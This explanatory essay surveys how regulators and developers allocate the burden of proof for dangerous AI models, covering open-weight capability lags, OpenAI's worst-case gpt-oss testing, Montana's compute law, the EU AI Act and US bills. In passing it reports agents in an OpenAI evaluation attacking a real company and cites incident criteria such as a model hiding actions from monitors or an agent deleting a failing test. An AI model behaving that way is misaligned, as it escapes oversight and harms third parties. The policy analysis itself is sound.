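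AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched one nearly seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October, when the newer GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. Since the two organisations use different tests, we can't infer that the gap widened over the summer.

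A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI does not claim to know whether open models will make similar ones.

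If the lag holds at four to seven months, an ability that appears in a closed model in January will reach open models between May and August. Defenders with early access can repair a lot of software in that time, but it is a short time for a government to act. Commerce restricted Fable the day after Amazon's chief executive raised his concerns, but a rule that goes through public notice and comment can easily take longer than seven months. The ability may also be cheap to use once it reaches open models. AISI paid about $85 for each long attack simulation with Anthropic's Opus models and estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

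### How OpenAI tested a model it could not recall

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language models in several years. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is of little use if people can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to release it.

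OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" capability threshold, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's staff acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking.

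On the first question, they compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two were about equal. In hacking, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

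Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges given 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws at home could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system that many times would probably attract attention.

The answer to the second question was less clear. On most biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. But the altered version was generally the strongest open model, and it beat DeepSeek's by about three to five points in SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may have added slightly to biological capability, but their case depends on the claim that it did not "significantly" advance the frontier. The next developer could make the same claim about a model that beats gpt-oss by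 another four points. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually take open models to High without any obvious jump. The first question matters because High is a fixed limit that doesn't move when a competitor releases a model.

OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. But limited training data, simple tools, and tests that were mostly harmless substitutes for an attacker's steps made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The argument also depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. If that judgement was wrong, showing that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 does not show that gpt-oss was below the threshold.

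Tests in 2025 could not show what people would later be able to do with the model. A developer can reopen the safety case for a closed model when its tools or users change, but the case for an open model has to hold for every tool that anyone adds for as long as copies exist. If the price of the dangerous training halves each year, an attack that required $2 million of training in 2025 will require $250,000 in 2028.

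OpenAI accepted the burden of producing evidence, tested the version an attacker would build, and published results that were not all in its favour. The government tests of open models in 2026 had a different purpose. AISI, for example, planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public, so its results could warn defenders but not inform the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach the High threshold if AI kept improving at a similar pace. A developer that ran the same test on such a model would find that it reached High, and could then defend publication only by arguing that others had already reached that level.

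### Montana's right to compute

Montana wrote default-allow into law with its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, calls it the first of its kind in the world.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources includes software, algorithms and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers a downloaded model. The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights.

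A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- acting against conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
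- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list is open-ended, so its omission of weapons and cyberattacks doesn't matter much. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature (2025) recognised only interests in public health or safety. Dropping that limit made it slightly easier for the government to justify restrictions.

Suppose Montana wanted to ban possession of an open model that had a 40% chance of helping people make a biological weapon. Preventing an epidemic is surely a compelling interest. But the state would also have to show that the ban was "demonstrably necessary", and it would probably fail if the evidence of danger was inconclusive, even if *H* was a thousand times *B*. The ban would be harder still to justify if residents could download an equally capable model, because banning only one would protect nobody. A court might also ask whether the state could control laboratory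 supplies instead. The Act protects only lawful purposes, which excludes building a weapon, but nobody else knows a person's purpose when they download a file.

The Act protects owning and using these resources but doesn't expressly mention publishing them, so a court might have to decide whether a developer that posts its weights online is "using" them. A later legislature could also repeal or amend the Act because it is an ordinary statute, although its findings tie the right to the property and free expression clauses of Montana's constitution.

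The Montana law binds only state and local government. It does not override federal law, so it would not have protected a Montana programmer from the order that took Fable offline, and it doesn't limit what OpenAI or Anthropic may refuse to do for her. But if she has a model's weights on her own computer, neither company can take them away, and the state would have to justify doing so.

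## European law: presumptions that shift the burden

Montana's law puts the same burden on the government for almost any restriction. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the burden depends on the kind of system. An authority has to show that someone broke a ban. The *provider*, meaning the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, has to show that a high-risk system meets the rules. The developer of a very large general-purpose model has to rebut a presumption that the model poses a "systemic risk". The EU amended many of these rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus.

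### Banned practices and high-risk systems

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. To fine a company, an authority has to show that the company did what the article prohibits. It doesn't have to show that the particular system was dangerous, because legislators decided that when they wrote the ban.

The newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, depend partly on safeguards. The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material. The provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks it if the system foreseeably and repeatably makes such images without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable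 and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this.

An authority could establish the first half of that test by showing that ten simple prompts produce the images. The Omnibus doesn't specify who must prove that the safeguards were inadequate. But under its explanatory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider that never tested its filters could hardly show this, so in practice it carries at least a burden of production. A user breaks the ban only by using the generator for the purpose of making such material, and the authority would have to show that purpose.

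Under the Act, providers can't sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, without first drawing up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, even if nobody has suggested that the system is dangerous. But outside assessors mainly check biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification. Most other providers assess their own systems, so they don't initially have to prove compliance to anyone else.

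A provider can also avoid most of these duties under Article 6(3), which exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk of harm. Suppose a company wants to sell software that only sorts job applications by language. It documents its own assessment that the software is exempt, registers the software in an EU database and starts selling. National authorities can request the assessment, but nobody has to approve it. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to include a short summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption. Outsiders can therefore see that a company claimed the exemption but have less information for judging the claim, and officials have less information for choosing which assessments to request.

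The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system on sale by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### One model's path through Articles 51 and 52

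A *general-purpose model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, officials presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run will use about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it lasts 90 days, it will pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> on day 50. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. If the company settles its plan on 1 March, it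 has until 15 March, which may be before training begins.

The company believes its model will be harmless because most of the training data is translated speech. With its notification, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Commission guidelines require it to base these arguments on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In mid-March, though, the company has no finished model to test. It can offer results from smaller models trained on the same data, but a small model's failure at hacking is weak evidence that a much larger one will fail too.

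If these arguments don't convince the Commission, it rejects them and the model counts as posing systemic risk. The company therefore carries the burden of persuasion, and the Act sets no numerical standard for meeting it. The company can still sell the model. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the company must test the model for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. Publishing the model's weights would not exempt the company from these duties.

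Now suppose a rival trains a similar model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. No presumption applies, so the Commission has to make the case for designating it. If the evidence about both models is equally inconclusive, only the first developer gets the extra duties. If the Commission did designate the second model, its developer could request reassessment after six months, provided it had new reasons. The Act doesn't expressly give that right to a company whose rebuttal failed.

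The presumption may still be reasonable, even if it is wrong about most models above the threshold. The extra duties are much less burdensome than a ban, so they can be worthwhile even when the chance of danger is low. The same is true of the safeguards that developers add at their own thresholds.

### Whether compute is a good proxy

Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do. The European Commission partly concedes this objection in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which says that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or because of *scaffolding*, software that gives a model tools and helps it carry out long tasks.

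The relationship between compute and danger also changes over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a certain dangerous ability each year. If the ability takes 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025, it takes 10<sup>25</sup> in 2027 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2028, which is below the threshold for the presumption. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable.

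Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow an equally dangerous model to be trained with less compute. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models, but a model does not become safer when others surpass it.

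The main reply is that a developer knows its compute before training, and a regulator can check the figure against records. No test of dangerous ability has both advantages. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold based on other criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists these, including the model's number of parameters and the size or quality of its data. This reply seems good while crossing the threshold only means more testing and paperwork, but it would be weak under Miotti's proposal, in which compute alone could put a model off limits to every company.

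The presumption is also hard to rebut because it is unclear what a company must disprove. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. The translation company might show convincingly that its model can't hack anything, but it would have much more trouble showing that nobody could use the model to manipulate voters. The Commission could make rebuttal more realistic by saying which tests would be enough for each risk.

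### What the Commission must show before restricting a model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information (Article 91), test a model (Article 92) and require changes or a recall (Article 93). Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 adds a power to act before formal proceedings begin.

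| Step | What the Commission has to establish |
|---|---|
| Demand information | It needs the information to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate the model | Earlier information was insufficient, or it is investigating the systemic risk of a model in that class |
| Require measures against a systemic risk | Its evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
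| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Block the model temporarily | The case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and there is *prima facie* evidence of an infringement |

The Commission needs no evidence of danger to take the early steps, which is sensible because their purpose is to find it. The provider must supply what the Commission requests. During an evaluation, the Commission can demand the model's weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave Apollo, and they address the problem that the developer holds the evidence.

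The later steps are less satisfactory. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but Article 93 doesn't repeat this condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. A company would surely argue in court that a recall needs at least as much evidence, since EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate.

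A temporary block resembles the American order against Fable, but the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the provider broke the Act, not just a general worry about the model. Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, disclose the documents they mention and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Anthropic had no comparable chance to reply before the order took Fable offline. A provider under a temporary block might also have to wait to reply, because it can't see the Commission's file until the preliminary findings arrive. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

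The Commission has so far mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

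Another set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Act requires these summaries, so a missing one suggests a breach. But models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, which gives some companies an innocent explanation. Arab 48 notes that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

Mätzler notes that the AI Office labelled its letters "Simple request for information". The label could mislead providers, because the Act uses a similar term for optional requests about certain AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models must answer, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that they face fines if they don't.

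On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, which would make it less dependent on developers' own results. So far, none of its publicly known actions against general-purpose models has been a restriction.

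### How codes and standards help the provider

A provider can get a presumption of conformity by following a *harmonised standard*, a technical rulebook that European standards bodies write and the EU recognises. For example, a standard for hiring software might require error rates for men and women to differ by no more than two percentage points. A provider whose tests show a gap of 1.5 points can rely on the standard, and an authority that considers the software unfair has to show why. Without a standard, the provider has to persuade the authority that 1.5 points is acceptable.

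In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signatories may use the code to demonstrate compliance, but under the EU's Omnibus such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission doesn't have to presume that a signatory has complied. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard has to show that its own method is adequate.

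A standard saves both sides a lot of argument, but it makes gaps in the rules more harmful. If the standard doesn't cover a danger, the provider can pass every test and keep the presumption until an authority finds the problem. Codes are safer in this respect and probably a better choice while the tests are changing quickly.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The AI Act governs which systems a company may sell and on what terms, while the revised Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay after a product injures someone. A victim can win compensation even if the product stays on sale, and a recall doesn't by itself entitle anyone to payment.

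The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* covers products that first reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether or not people pay for it, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not for property used only for work or data used for work. A job applicant rejected because of faulty hiring software can't claim for the lost salary alone under the directive.

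Under Article 10, the claimant bears the ordinary burden of proving that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is difficult because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure do, as Chambers' *Defective by design* notes. The Directive therefore imposes duties to disclose evidence and creates several rebuttable presumptions.

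Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an AI app, first sold in January 2027, that recommends insulin doses. It recommends 30 units instead of her usual 10, and she spends a week in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. She has a screenshot and her medical records, which should make her claim plausible. Under Article 9, a court must then order the company, at her request, to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can also obtain relevant evidence from her, such as her glucose meter readings, if it shows that it needs them.

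The court presumes that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm, as an excessive insulin dose does.

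Now suppose the company discloses everything, but no expert can work out why the model chose 30 units. Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what she wants presumed is likely.

Her expert runs the app on the records of 1,000 similar patients, and it gives a dangerous recommendation for 20 of them. The company replies that she probably entered her meal incorrectly. If the judge puts the chance of a defect at 60%, Article 10(4) helps her only where the ordinary standard of proof is higher than 60%. Where a defect need only be more likely than not, she would have proved it anyway. German civil courts normally require something much closer to certainty, so the presumption could decide the case there.

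The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might use its logs to show that she entered 300 grams of carbohydrate instead of 30. She could answer that a safe app would have flagged such an unusual entry, since courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose later if a software update under its control caused the defect.

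### Whether presumptions punish complexity

Law firms have said these rules reverse the burden of proof. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted* stresses that a claimant may need to show only that a defect was "likely". The worry is that a company could have to pay for a safe product because the product is hard to understand.

To trigger the presumption, the claimant has to show that her claim is likely, not just that the case is complex. Requiring the company to rebut the presumption is fair when it has better evidence than she does, but this helps less when nobody, including the company, can explain the model's answer. Combining two presumptions can also lead to unfair results. If there is a 60% chance that the app was defective, and a 60% chance that a defect in it would have caused her injury, the chance that a defect caused the injury is only 36%. A court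 that presumes both could make the company pay even though it was probably not responsible. Ordinary trials have a similar problem when judges assess each part of a claim separately, but in those trials the claimant has to do more to prove each part.

This objection should be judged by whether the presumption discourages useful products, since product liability has never required proof that the manufacturer was careless. Suppose a simple dosing formula injures 10 patients in every 100,000, while a complex model injures four and its maker also has to pay three people it didn't injure. The maker of the complex model still has an advantage, because it pays seven people instead of 10. If it had to pay more than six people it didn't injure, the rule would penalise the safer product. Courts can limit unfounded claims by applying the word "likely" strictly, and companies can reduce them by keeping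 logs of what the user entered and what the model recommended.

In 2022 the Commission proposed similar help for people whose claims depend on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes this proposal, the AI Liability Directive, as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Someone who sues a hospital for using a sound AI system carelessly therefore still depends mainly on national law and may have to prove the hospital's fault without any of the presumptions available against the app's manufacturer.

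## United States bills of 2026: who would have to prove what to block a model

The European Commission can temporarily block a model if it has preliminary evidence that the provider broke the AI Act. The United States has no comparable law, so the Commerce Department used export rules against Fable 5. Six days later, House members from both parties asked the administration to explain the order and say whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same, as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post. LawAI, a legal research group, called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and considered federal legislation urgently needed. Members of Congress have since proposed very different rules about what officials would have to prove, but none had become law by early December 2026.

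### The voluntary review and the accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework for voluntary review of advanced models before release. According to the Atlantic Council, the National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks that determine which models the framework covers. The standards institute that houses CAISI, the government's established model tester, has only a supporting role. Semafor reported in August that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The White House was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

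Nobody has to prove anything under this arrangement. A developer may decline the review, and one that accepts may release its model even if the tests are inconclusive or worrying. Release is therefore allowed by default, though developers still face the threat of another order like the one against Fable.

Semafor's columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but he doubts that the government is hiding a good test, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weak one for keeping the test secret, since outside researchers could help improve a poor test. He also thinks the review gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would naturally keep private. This justifies withholding the test results, but not the criteria for restricting a model. The Atlantic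 Council would make those criteria public even if some technical details stayed classified.

In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor may find evidence that officials would otherwise never see, but a company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a voluntary commitment rather than a law.

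### Two bills that differ over who decides first

By early November, Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

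An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Anthropic lost its best public model because of a letter in June, so it has an obvious interest in making Commerce persuade a judge before blocking a model, though that could still be a good idea.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and as in Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. But the commerce secretary could suspend a model without asking a judge.

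The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. He would have to share all the information he relied on, and would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

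The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules, which require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If officials and judges applied that definition, Commerce could justify an order even if it thought the danger less likely than not. The secretary, or a hearing officer he designates, would decide whether Commerce had met the standard.

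The duty to share evidence would have helped Anthropic in June, when it didn't know what it had to disprove. The clause has no exception for classified material, so officials might leave their best intelligence out of a case or try to keep a model off the market by other means. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent the latter by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who can't show such a risk could cite another ground, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service will obtain the model, and use export controls as before.

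The bill also addresses marginal (added) risk. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. However, the definition covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and anyone can download an open model. Anthropic's argument that Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable had done might therefore fail under the first clause but succeed under the second.

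### Waiting for an incident

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives in July. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. An appeals court could review the order, which would have no expiry date.

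A past event is usually easier to prove than a future danger. The secretary could subpoena the logs, and companies would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Qualifying events would include ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also a model hiding an action from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Read literally, the last criterion could cover a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code. The main limit is that the secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident.

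*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the secretary can't use this power until something has happened, however dangerous a model may be.

The incident must also happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the test ended when the agents attacked a real company. But the bill applies to systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released the model, so the attack might still fall outside it. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and it should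 make clear whether it covers such attacks.

### Asking developers to prove reasonable care

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different kind of rule. It would place developers under a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers are taking these precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

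A developer can meet this burden by showing that it took reasonable care, without proving that its model is safe. It might show that it ran the usual tests, hired an outside evaluator and fixed the problems they found. The developer could still have taken reasonable care even if the model later turned out to be dangerous. This largely avoids the objection that nobody can prove safety. But if nobody knows how to make a particular model safe, ordinary precautions may be reasonable and still not be enough to make it safe.

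The senators have also discussed letting the government block models it judges unsafe and letting companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that they had published no text by mid-September and were still debating how much power to give the government. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. At one point, disagreements with Anthropic put a deal on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited by the news service Newsquawk.

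Opponents blocked another proposal, which would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to a model before release. With that access, the board would not have to rely entirely on the developer's account of the model. But unless the board could also refuse a release, a developer could still release a worrying model after the 45 days.

| | Voluntary review | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate talks |
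|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Developer submits the model | Commerce | Commerce | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Who must prove what | Nobody | Commerce: a near-term risk of large-scale harm | Commerce: an imminent catastrophic risk | Homeland Security: an incident has occurred | Developer: reasonable steps |
| Standard | None for release | Not public | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | Not stated | Not settled |
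| Who decides | Developer | Federal judge | Commerce, then a court | Homeland Security, then a court | Government, then a court |
| Access to evidence | What the developer shares | Outside evaluators | Outside evaluators; developer sees Commerce's evidence | Incident reports and subpoenas | Proof on request |
| Time limit | Submission 30 days before release | Evaluators report within 72 hours | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | None for the order | Not settled |
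| If the evidence is inconclusive | Model stays available | Model stays available | A short suspension is possible | Model stays available | Developer may fail its duty |

### One warning under each rule

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a newly released model can break into practice networks that no earlier model could. The evaluator believes the model could help criminals carry out an attack that does $2 billion in damage, but can narrow the chance of this in the next year only to between 1% and 30%. Nobody has yet misused the model, and its benefits are worth $200 million a year.

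Under the voluntary framework, the developer may leave the model on the market. The government can ask the developer to withdraw it or find grounds for another export order. The secretary of Homeland Security cannot act under the AI Kill Switch Act because no incident has occurred, and would have to wait for one even if the evaluator were certain that an attack was coming.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to show a sufficient risk of harm, which is easier than showing that harm will probably happen. How much easier depends on how large the risk has to be. The FRONTIER Act requires it to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no percentage. Suppose the chance that a model leads to an attack is between 1% and 30%, with every value equally likely. If a 5% chance is material, there is about an 86% probability that the risk is large enough, and Commerce should win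 under most standards of proof. If the chance has to be 20%, that probability falls to about 34%, and Commerce would lose if it had to show that the risk was more likely than not to be large enough. The outcome could therefore depend on how a judge reads "material", even if nobody disputes the evidence.

Commerce must also show that the risk is imminent, which the FRONTIER Act defines as "present or impending". Commerce would argue that the risk has been present since the model's release, even if an attack is months away. The developer would reply that this makes every material risk from a released model imminent. The developer's reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the bill's definition favours Commerce.

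The bill gives evaluators a separate test that closely resembles an expected-loss calculation. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If the benefits are $200 million and an attack could cause a $2 billion loss, the precautions fail when the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. The middle of the evaluator's range is 15.5%, so the precautions fail. But Commerce can't suspend the model unless the risk is also imminent. The suspension test doesn't include benefits, so Commerce could suspend a model that does far more good than harm.

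Evaluators also have reasons to be too strict or too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. This gives the evaluator more reason to avoid missing a danger than to avoid raising a false alarm. But the developer hires the evaluator, and may prefer one that raises fewer alarms.

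Under the Senate's duty of care, the developer might satisfy Commerce by showing that it had tested the model and added the usual safeguards. It might not have to show even that, because this danger comes from cyberattacks and, as Stan notes, Cruz has described the talks as being about biological or nuclear threats.

### Whether a judge should decide first

The main argument for going to a judge first is that officials may act in secret or for political reasons. Lutnick's letter gave no specific explanation, and in the separate dispute with the Pentagon, a California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A judge can examine classified evidence in private and demand an explanation before customers lose access to the model.

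The FRONTIER Act offers a much weaker check. No court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A company that thought an order was punishment for its speech would apparently have to wait for the final order. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, the company might never get a ruling. Fable was offline for 19 days, so a similar suspension could begin and end without any judge considering it.

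The court could overturn even a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the model was probably safe would therefore have to uphold the order if the secretary's contrary view was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, Commerce would presumably have to persuade the judge.

One objection to requiring a judge's approval is delay. In the example, the expected loss from an attack is about $310 million a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, waiting five days for a judge adds about $4 million. A mistaken 45-day suspension loses about $25 million in benefits. Assuming the judge makes no mistakes, the wait is worthwhile if it prevents at least one mistaken suspension for every six orders Commerce seeks. But if officials expect an attack this week, most of the risk falls within those five days. In such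 cases, federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side.

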